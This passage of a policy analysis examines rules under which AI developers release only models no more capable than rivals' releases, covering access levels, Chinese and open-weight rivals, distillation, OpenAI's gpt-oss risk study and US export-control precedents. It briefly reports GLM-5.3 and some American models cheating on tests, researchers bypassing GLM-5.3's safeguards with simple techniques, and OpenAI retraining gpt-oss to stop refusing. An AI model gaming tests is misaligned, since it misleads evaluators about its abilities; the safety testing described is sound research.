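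If a matching rule counted every release equally, a limited release could justify a general one. From 7 April, OpenAI could have sold Mythos-level hacking to anyone because about fifty organisations could already use it under contract. From 7 May, Anthropic could have done the same because of GPT-5.5-Cyber, if that model really matched Mythos. Neither company did this, and both kept guardrails on their public models. GPT-5.5-Cyber would not have permitted Fable 5's overall lead, since it is GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Fable 5 would have broken a strict matching rule on 9 June whichever of these OpenAI releases counted, though Anthropic had not promised to follow such a rule.

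If the rule counts a developer's own past releases, the developer could also use one release to justify the next. If limited releases counted in full, Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to partners in April would have justified nearly all of the capability in its general release of Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic judged Mythos 5 only slightly stronger. Any developer could raise its own limit this way, with a limited release followed by a general one, without waiting for a rival.

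The June suspension exposes another gap in the rule. A rival planning a 20 June launch could have counted Fable 5 if the rule covered every model Anthropic had ever released, but not if it covered only models outsiders could use that day.

### Whether announcing a withheld model does harm

One objection to limited releases is that announcing them spurs rivals, even if those rivals never use the model. Amodei accepts the general point, writing in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Published scores give rivals a target and may help their managers argue for more money and computing power.

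The events of 2026 are weak evidence for this objection. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, and GPT-5.5 came close after 16 days. OpenAI could hardly have built a model and tested it with nearly 200 partners in that time, so the announcement does not explain GPT-5.5's abilities. It may have influenced the launch date or the decision to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI already had a GPT-5.4-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. Any effect on development would show up in models begun after April, where it would be hard to separate from everything else pushing the companies forward.

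Defenders of Anthropic's approach reply that partner access allows time to repair software before attackers get similar tools, and there is decent evidence that partners used the time. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and the maintainers fixed both. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

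It is less clear how much of that increase came from the model itself. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clear advance was in exploiting flaws, a skill that matters more to attackers but also helps defenders confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

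The reply justifies giving defenders the model, and probably telling the public about the danger. It is a weaker reason for publishing the model's record coding scores, which the partners did not need in order to fix their software. A developer worried about spurring on rivals could publish the security findings at once and show the other scores only to outside evaluators until general release. But the public would then find it harder to check whether the developer was ahead.

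How much time defenders gain also depends on how rivals respond. If a release to partners permits a rival to sell the same capability to everyone, the developer shortens the head start it meant to give defenders.

### Wording that matches like with like

The remedy is to compare each release only with rival releases that reach at least as many kinds of user. Let k be 1 for vetted users, 2 for anyone who can pay or sign up, and 3 for anyone who can download the weights. Write rᵢₖ for the capability of the model that developer i wants to offer at level k. The rule becomes

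rᵢₖ ≤ max rⱼₗ, taken over all rivals j in Sᵢ and all levels l ≥ k.

Suppose the best rival model available to vetted users scores 100, the best on general sale scores 90, and the best with downloadable weights scores 75. The developer may give vetted users a model scoring up to 100, but may sell nothing above 90 and post no weights above 75. A rival's general release also permits a limited release at the same level, since vetted users could already buy the rival's model.

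In words, the clause might read:

"We will not offer any group of users a model more capable than the best one a rival already offers to that group or a wider one. The groups are vetted users, anyone who can pay or sign up, and anyone who can download the weights. Capability means what users can get from a model with its safeguards in place, including by known ways of bypassing them. A model that has only been announced does not count. A model does not count while its developer has withdrawn it, but restoring it is not a new release. Our own earlier releases count on the same terms."

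This clause would have forbidden Project Glasswing, because on 7 April no rival offered vetted users anything as strong at hacking. A drafter who thinks the programme was worthwhile needs an exemption: "We may exceed this limit for vetted users who maintain critical software, if our terms restrict them to defending it. Such a release justifies only other releases under this exemption." OpenAI could then have responded by releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders, as it did, but could not have cited Glasswing to justify a general release. The exemption should also cap the number of organisations with access, or require the developer to publish that number, because Anthropic's group grew quickly.

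Developers already make some comparisons of this kind. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compared the company's general model with rivals' general models on most tests, but for hacking it compared Mythos 5.2, which is for verified users, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but according to a note under the results, each company ran its own set of tasks, so the scores do not show which model was better at hacking.

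## Deciding which rivals count, including Chinese and open-weight developers

People who count different rivals can disagree about whether a release broke the rule, even when they agree on every model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, is a good test case. OpenAI had not promised to follow the rule, but GPT-5.4 was so close to the best rival model that whether it would have broken the rule depends on which rivals are counted.

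Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 at 156.1 on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale where GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table compares GPT-5.4 with the best rival model available that day, with no margin or waiting time.

| Reference set | Best rival model | Ceiling | Verdict on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies' closed models | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Allowed, 0.5 below |
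| Closed models from any country | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Allowed, 0.5 below |
| All models, including Chinese and open-weight ones | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Allowed, 0.5 below |
| Open-weight models only | Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot | 148.2 | Forbidden, 7.9 above |

Adding every Chinese developer to the list of US companies does not change the verdict. Removing Google reverses it, because the next best rival was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 155.3. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version that OpenAI released the same day, scored 157.7 and would have broken the rule under all four sets. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.4 runs from about 153 to 164, so a verdict that depended on half a point was uncertain.

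Counting only open-weight rivals would suit someone who thinks a developer adds little danger by selling a model no stronger than those anyone can already download. This choice is very strict. Even after Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, reached 151.6 on 20 April, OpenAI would still have been waiting to release GPT-5.4.

Chinese models matter much more to a developer that wants to post its own weights. Under the like-with-like wording, such a developer's limit is the best model people can already download, which is usually Chinese. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 set that limit at 151.6, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. An American developer could have had up to 10.8 points more room if Chinese models counted.

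### How far behind they are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, the shorter recent lag suggests that the gap between Chinese and US models has narrowed, though the two comparisons cover different models and periods.

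Government testers have made their own estimates. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

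pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the scores that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equal to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

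Chinese developers released stronger models that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also includes GLM-5.2, and separates short hacking tasks from long simulated attacks. According to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete working attacks on software by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could.

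| Tester and date | Model and skill | American model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
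| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3, building exploits | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025. Its 2026 range is 4 to 7 months, so the lag has shrunk on comparable tests. The table's last row understates how close Zhipu came to the public frontier, because no model of Mythos Preview's class was on general sale until June, about three months before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3.

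Looser estimates vary more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the Chinese lag at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), an introduction to a Chinese translation of its report. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in the same outlet's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the lag to as much as nine months. A rule that relied on any one of these figures would soon be out of date.

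### Why the numbers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how score differences are converted into months of lag. Scores rise in jumps as developers release new models, so a trailing model rarely has the same score as an earlier leader. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway: comparing the trailing model with the leading model that scores just above it, comparing it with the one just below, or fitting smooth lines to both groups.

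Kimi K2.6 shows how much this choice matters. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Its lag was more than eight months measured from GPT-5's release, but five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. A rough version of the smooth-line method also gives about five months, since Kimi K2.6 scored 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year.

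Percentages are a worse measure of the gap, because they can make a large difference in ability look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But on the ECI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is only 20% below GPT-5.4 Pro, and hardly anyone would call those two models close.

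The choice of tests matters too. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The table shows some of the scores from CAISI's tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
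|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language (non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost badly on the last three tests. The mathematics tests are nearly useless for comparing leading models, which all get almost everything right. A drafter would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with Opus 4.6 from the first two tests alone, but that it was far behind from the last three alone. Public test questions can also leak into training data, which raises a model's score without making it more useful.

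A model can also get correct answers by cheating, as GLM-5.3 did for some answers in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). An evaluator who checks only the final answer would credit the model with skill it may not have. American models cheat on tests too, so this is a reason to inspect how models from every country reach their answers.

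Kimi K3, a larger Moonshot model released on 16 July, shows how a general impression of a model can mislead. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Three days after that article, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser flaws, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Those US models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none. In the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

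Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models' hacking ability had improved but remained well below the frontier, which had jumped in April. The comparison is preliminary because the testers based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Under a rule that counts only the capabilities users can get, a Chinese model with weak safeguards could set the public ceiling for hacking even if American models are stronger when tested without safeguards.

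With GLM-5.3, the choice of which rivals count had practical consequences. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anyone could therefore download a model with hacking skills that Anthropic was still reserving for vetted users.

### Whether to count Chinese developers

The case for counting Chinese developers as rivals is that people outside China can use their models, which makes those models part of the public frontier. People can also keep using the open-weight ones, because developers cannot recall them.

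American companies already use these models widely, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated them jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees also cite public reports that attackers used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model in breaching several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. They concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

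The usual reason for leaving Chinese developers out is that they trail, so counting them rarely changes the ceiling. Their models have trailed closed American ones since 2023, but this shows only that counting them is usually harmless. They might also stop trailing if the rule worked. If the American companies all matched one another and public progress stopped, Chinese models could catch up in roughly four to eight months, based on recent lags. If they then moved ahead, American companies that did not count them would have to stay below a level anyone could buy or download, and would probably drop the rule.

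Another objection is that Chinese companies may not face the same pressures. Restraint is partly meant to encourage rivals to copy it, and a Chinese company is less likely to lose recruits or customers to Anthropic because of Anthropic's safety practices. The House committees describe developers that bear heavy losses with the help of state investment and subsidised computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. These are good reasons to doubt that Chinese developers would reciprocate, but they matter less to the reference set, because a rival's model is included for what people can do with it, whether or not its developer would show restraint.

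The more serious worry is that a company wanting to release a stronger model can always use the national race as an excuse, by saying that China is about to release one.

Anthropic's paper sets out the strongest version of the national argument. The company wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression and gain a military advantage. It also argues on safety grounds that if Chinese laboratories are level or only a little behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. With a larger lead, American companies could take more care.

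That last point matters, but it applies at least as strongly among American companies. In early March, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model within about a point and a half of the others on the ECI, much closer than any Chinese rival was. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). They would still face that pressure with a two-year lead over China.

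Critics also question the motives behind the wider argument. The introduction on Huxiu, which is about the think tank's report and not Anthropic's paper, describes American warnings about Chinese AI as a product of adversarial thinking, used to lobby for suppressing China. Even if that view is wrong, Anthropic would gain commercially from policies that weaken cheaper competitors. In May, Anthropic also wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release, but over the next four months Moonshot and Zhipu posted the weights of three of the strongest open models yet.

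Anthropic's policy goal does not require any American company to lead the others, because American companies could match one another and still be ahead of China together, at least for a while. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on limits first and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones where possible. He thought this could gain time without giving up the American lead.

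Counting Chinese developers on the same terms as everyone else is the best answer to companies that use China as an excuse to go further. A Chinese model raises the ceiling only if people can already use it and it scores above the best American one, so a model that is only expected does not count. A company that still wants to exceed the ceiling because of China can argue for changing the rule, but it cannot claim to be following it.

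### When the rival's model is a copy of yours

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes a problem for a matching rule when a rival distills your model, because the capabilities you then match may have come from it.

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and the House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this through proxy networks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the accusation, but it also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and need substantial computing power even to copy effectively, so copying cannot explain everything they have achieved. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model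 on another model's answers, might help explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building attacks. This is plausible, since distillation can use only the answers the original model gives, and American companies block most requests for help building attacks.

Copying does little to weaken the rule if companies may only match rivals' models. If A has released a model scoring 100 and C makes a copy scoring 95, the copy gives A no extra room, as long as A's own past releases count. Copying matters more if the rule allows a margin above rivals' scores, which already lets companies raise one another's limits. If C copies A's model and improves it by one point to 101, a margin of 2 lets A go to 103. A then appears to be following a rival but is mostly building on its own work.

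Limited releases create a worse loophole. Suppose A gives vetted partners a model scoring 100 and sells the public a model scoring 90. C gets hold of a partner's account, trains a copy that scores 98 and posts the weights. A may now sell a model scoring 98 to everyone, because a rival has already released one. Even if A didn't intend this, the rule should not reward it for guarding its partners' accounts badly.

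It is better to restrict how copied models count than to exclude them entirely. If an outside investigator finds that a model is substantially a copy of ours, it cannot raise our limit for any group of users above what we have already offered that group, but other developers may still count it. In the example above, A would stay at 90 for the public, while a company that had nothing to do with the copying could go to 98. Excluding copied models entirely would ignore a real change in what the public can do, since a copy is just as useful to an attacker as the original. It would also let a developer discredit any inconvenient rival by alleging theft.

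This provision keeps A's released models less capable than one that anyone can download, and A's customers may leave for C. "Substantially" also needs a definition, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability comes from copying. An investigator could count the harvested answers in account records, but A keeps those records and has a stake in the result, so the provision should apply only after someone independent has examined them.

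### Criteria for including a rival

It is better to write down what makes a rival's model count than to list companies by name. A list would be simpler, but it would date quickly. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), China has dozens of strong developers that take turns in the lead. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek had overtaken it by April 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country in June. A list drawn up in January that named only DeepSeek would have missed most of what mattered by summer.

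To count, a rival's model should have shown independent capability. An outside evaluator should have tested it on benchmarks its developer did not choose, including some the developer could not have seen, and the provision on copying should apply. CAISI's figures for DeepSeek's V4 Pro would meet this standard, but DeepSeek's own would not.

The rival's model should already be available on similar terms to the customers a developer wants to serve. Kimi K3 counted only as a hosted model when Moonshot launched it in July. It began to count for open-weight releases once Moonshot had posted the weights, under what TechInformed describes as a custom licence. Licences need checking because some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did,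 those models would no longer count for a developer that sells mainly outside China.

Finally, people should actually be using the rival's model as a substitute, so that a developer can't cite an obscure model that scores well on tests but that nobody relies on. Price is useful evidence of this. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far but is cheap enough to try many times. Usage figures are less reliable, because companies can adapt and rename an open-weight model without disclosing its origin, and because a handful of attackers, the users who matter most, would barely show up in them. Substitution should therefore settle doubtful cases but never exclude a model that outside testers have found dangerous.

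In a policy, the criteria might read:

"We count a model from any country if an independent evaluator has tested it on the benchmarks listed below and the users we intend to serve can already obtain it on similar terms. If it is unclear whether those users treat it as an alternative to ours, the evaluator decides. If an independent investigator finds that a model is substantially a copy of ours, that model cannot raise our limit for any group above what we have already offered that group."

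By these criteria, GLM-5.3 counted from September 2026, because CAISI had tested it and anyone could download it. It would have raised the highest level of hacking ability among released models, while American companies' models would still have set the highest level for most other work. A developer applying the rule would therefore have needed separate limits for hacking and for other work.

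## Using comparison tests that already exist

Once a developer knows which rivals count, it still has to show that one of them already offers an equally capable model. Others have had to make similar comparisons for their own purposes. OpenAI made one before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. US export officials included a comparison test in a January 2025 rule on AI models, and they have a much older procedure for comparing goods such as chip-making machines with what rivals already offer.

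### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI could not recall the gpt-oss weights once it released them, so it paid more attention than it had for earlier releases to how much the models would add to what attackers could already do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company measured this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

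They expected attackers to retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves. They first rewarded it for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not have built such a model from scratch.

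Retraining changed some results. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model had no ability in this area.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The table shows the results.

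| Test | Against the open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | Level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written questions about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all three | Worse |
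| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |
| Hacking | Not compared | Level or worse |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not significantly advance the frontier. They report that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

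A matching rule with no margin would have barred OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss, because the model beat every open-weight rival on the troubleshooting test even before retraining. OpenAI argued that the lead was small. That may be reasonable, but Wallace and colleagues give no figure for how large a lead would have been too large, so nobody can check whether this one was small enough.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. OpenAI retrained only its own model, and rival models might have scored higher with the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most differences in set-up probably favoured gpt-oss. A developer judging its own release should prefer a bias in this direction, because if a rival model still comes out ahead, the developer can be fairly confident that the rival model is more capable.

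Test settings can affect a model's score as much as retraining can. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. With tools and high effort, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9%. A developer could make its model look weaker than a rival's by testing it at low effort. Wallace and colleagues used the highest setting, and a matching rule should require it too.

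OpenAI chose the comparison models and most of the tests, and decided whether to release. In biology, its choice of open-weight rivals was hard to fault. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished, but including them could only have helped OpenAI.

The hacking comparison was weaker because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. The results therefore don't show whether people could already download a model that was as good at hacking. Under the like-with-like wording, a closed model cannot justify releasing weights. The comparison instead supported the argument that gpt-oss was below "High", the level in OpenAI's safety policy at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so gpt-oss was too if it was no better at hacking than o3.

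The second argument matters because other developers can repeat the first. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the next company could use it as the baseline and argue that its own model added only a little more risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels through such small steps, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed limit such as "High" would stop the series, as long as developers did not move it. In biology, the limit was already close, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as a High-capability model the month before it released gpt-oss.

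### The AI Diffusion Rule's moving threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, tied a legal limit to the best open-weight model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but one part required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS intended to refuse most applications, except for exports to 18 close partners such as Britain and Japan. Foreign customers could still use these models through an interface.

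BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, reasoning that people who wanted a model to do harm would have no reason to steal one weaker than what they could download. A match-not-exceed rule rests on much the same reasoning, though BIS was worried about theft rather than a race.

To apply the exemption, officials or exporters would first find the most capable published model, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate C, the number of operations needed to train a model that capable. A closed model would need a licence only if its developer had trained it with at least

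max(10^26, C) operations.

In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the licensing threshold started there. If someone had then published an open-weight model with capabilities that took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 still would. The threshold could "float upwards", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff put it in *The Parting Blow*, without BIS writing a new rule.

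Anyone's release could raise the threshold, whether Chinese or American, including the exporter's own. Since publishing weights needed no licence, a company could have freed its closed models from control by publishing an equally strong open one. That would have made sense to BIS, because thieves would then have had nothing to gain from stealing the closed models. Under a matching rule, however, the same exemption would let a developer raise its own ceiling by publishing a model.

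BIS would have judged the published model by its benchmark scores and the closed model by the computation used to train it. Yet BIS itself noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability out of the same computation. In the example above, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have been better than the best published model and still have been exempt. C also depends on whose methods one assumes, since a more efficient laboratory would need fewer operations to reach the same score.

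One practical reason to use computation was that developers set a computing budget before they start training, so they could have known early whether they would need a licence. They learn benchmark scores only after training. BIS called computation a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures.

A combined benchmark score can also hide the abilities BIS was worried about. A closed model with a mediocre average could be unusually good at tasks involving weapons or hacking, and it would have been exempt despite being worth stealing.

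BIS also had to decide when a modified open-weight model becomes a new one. Companies could retrain a published model and keep the result private without a licence if the extra training stayed below a limit. BIS's explanation of the rule puts the limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 10^25 operations or 10%. A matching rule needs a similar limit, or a developer could download a rival's model, improve it considerably and present the result as the rival's work.

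The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Energy Department were to determine which open-weight model was the most powerful. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling. This division of labour would suit a matching rule, with an independent body setting the reference point, the developer applying it in easy cases, and someone else deciding the hard ones.

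Nobody tried the moving threshold. According to WilmerHale, BIS did not believe that any existing model had reached the level of the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that officials would not enforce the rule. The department objected to the burden on companies and to the offence the rule gave dozens of countries by assigning them second-tier status. The announcement did not mention the open-weight threshold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. There is therefore no evidence that a moving threshold works, and the withdrawal does not show that it fails.

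### Foreign availability in export law

Export officials have more experience with a procedure called foreign availability. A government gains little by stopping its own companies from selling something that buyers can get elsewhere. Under a 1979 law, companies can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national-security control on those grounds. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the export regulations, sets out four conditions that must all be met.

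The item must be "available-in-fact", meaning the country concerned makes it or can get it from a third country. For friendly countries, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if they could buy it only under a security licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls. Similarly, under the like-with-like wording, a model offered only to vetted partners doesn't count as a public release.

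The item must also come from a non-US source. Officials consider whether the foreign maker has financial links to an American company and how far the item is based on American technology. In a matching rule, the provision on copied models serves the same purpose.

The comparable product must be available in large enough quantities to make the export control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs. Quantity hardly matters for downloadable weights, although users still need chips to run them. It matters more for hosted models, because a rival can ration access to them with tiny quotas.

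Finally, the foreign item must be of comparable quality, which means it must have the characteristics listed in the control and resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute "relevant to the purpose" of the control. Technological approach hardly matters for AI, because an attacker does not care how a model works. The reference to purpose is more useful because it supports a separate limit on hacking ability in a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks.

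The regulations list many kinds of acceptable evidence, including samples, sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports and comparisons by independent laboratories. Usually no single item is enough. BIS gathers more information from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce. If a company requested the assessment, the Secretary must decide within four months of its start. The control stays in place in the meantime. OpenAI, by contrast, could release gpt-oss as soon as its own staff were satisfied.

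The President can override a finding of availability for six months, and for up to 12 more if talks are progressing, while the United States negotiates with the other government to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, the control ends. A developer could likewise hold back for a fixed period while it tried to persuade a rival to withdraw an unsafe model.

In one case, SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip makers, claimed on 16 July 2014 that China already produced a type of machine for etching circuits with plasma that American companies needed a licence to sell there. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened the case on 8 September and gave the public until 23 September to comment. It described the machines by their performance, as able to make features of 65 nanometres or less and keep variation across a wafer within 10%.

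SEMI's claims alone would have been weak evidence, because its members stood to gain from a favourable decision. BIS officials visited a company in China that made such machines and a factory there that used one. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) announced on 9 February that the Commerce Department had found that machines of comparable quality were available in China in sufficient quantity. BIS proposed that the United States ask its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to remove the control. In the meantime, a rule published in the Federal Register (2015) on 21 May made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers.

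The site visits are worth copying, since they correspond to an outside evaluator running the rival's model instead of reading its developer's claims. The proposed remedy is too permissive for a matching rule. According to the notices, officials checked whether Chinese machines met the control's thresholds, not whether they equalled the best American ones, and then proposed to lift the control on the whole category. Applied to AI, this remedy would let a developer release a model scoring 110 once a rival's model just reached a threshold of 90.

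The procedure is also slow. Nearly seven months passed between SEMI's claim and the decision, which is about as long as Chinese models have taken to catch up with American ones. If a developer had to wait that long for each ruling, the delay would act as a long lag window that nobody had chosen.

Part 768 is also out of date. In June 2026 its list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been American allies since 2004. BIS can revisit a finding when it learns of new evidence, but the regulations set no deadline for doing so. A matching rule needs an expiry date, particularly for hosted models, which a rival can withdraw or weaken after the developer has relied on them.

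### Combining them in a matching rule

A drafter could put the useful parts together in a clause on proof:

"Before each release, we will name the rival model and version we rely on. We will not release our model until an independent evaluator confirms that the users we intend to serve can obtain the rival model now, in the quantities they need, and that it equals ours in each skill listed below. The evaluator will test both models at their highest settings and remove any safeguards that users could remove. The finding expires after 90 days if we have not released by then, or at once if the rival withdraws its model."

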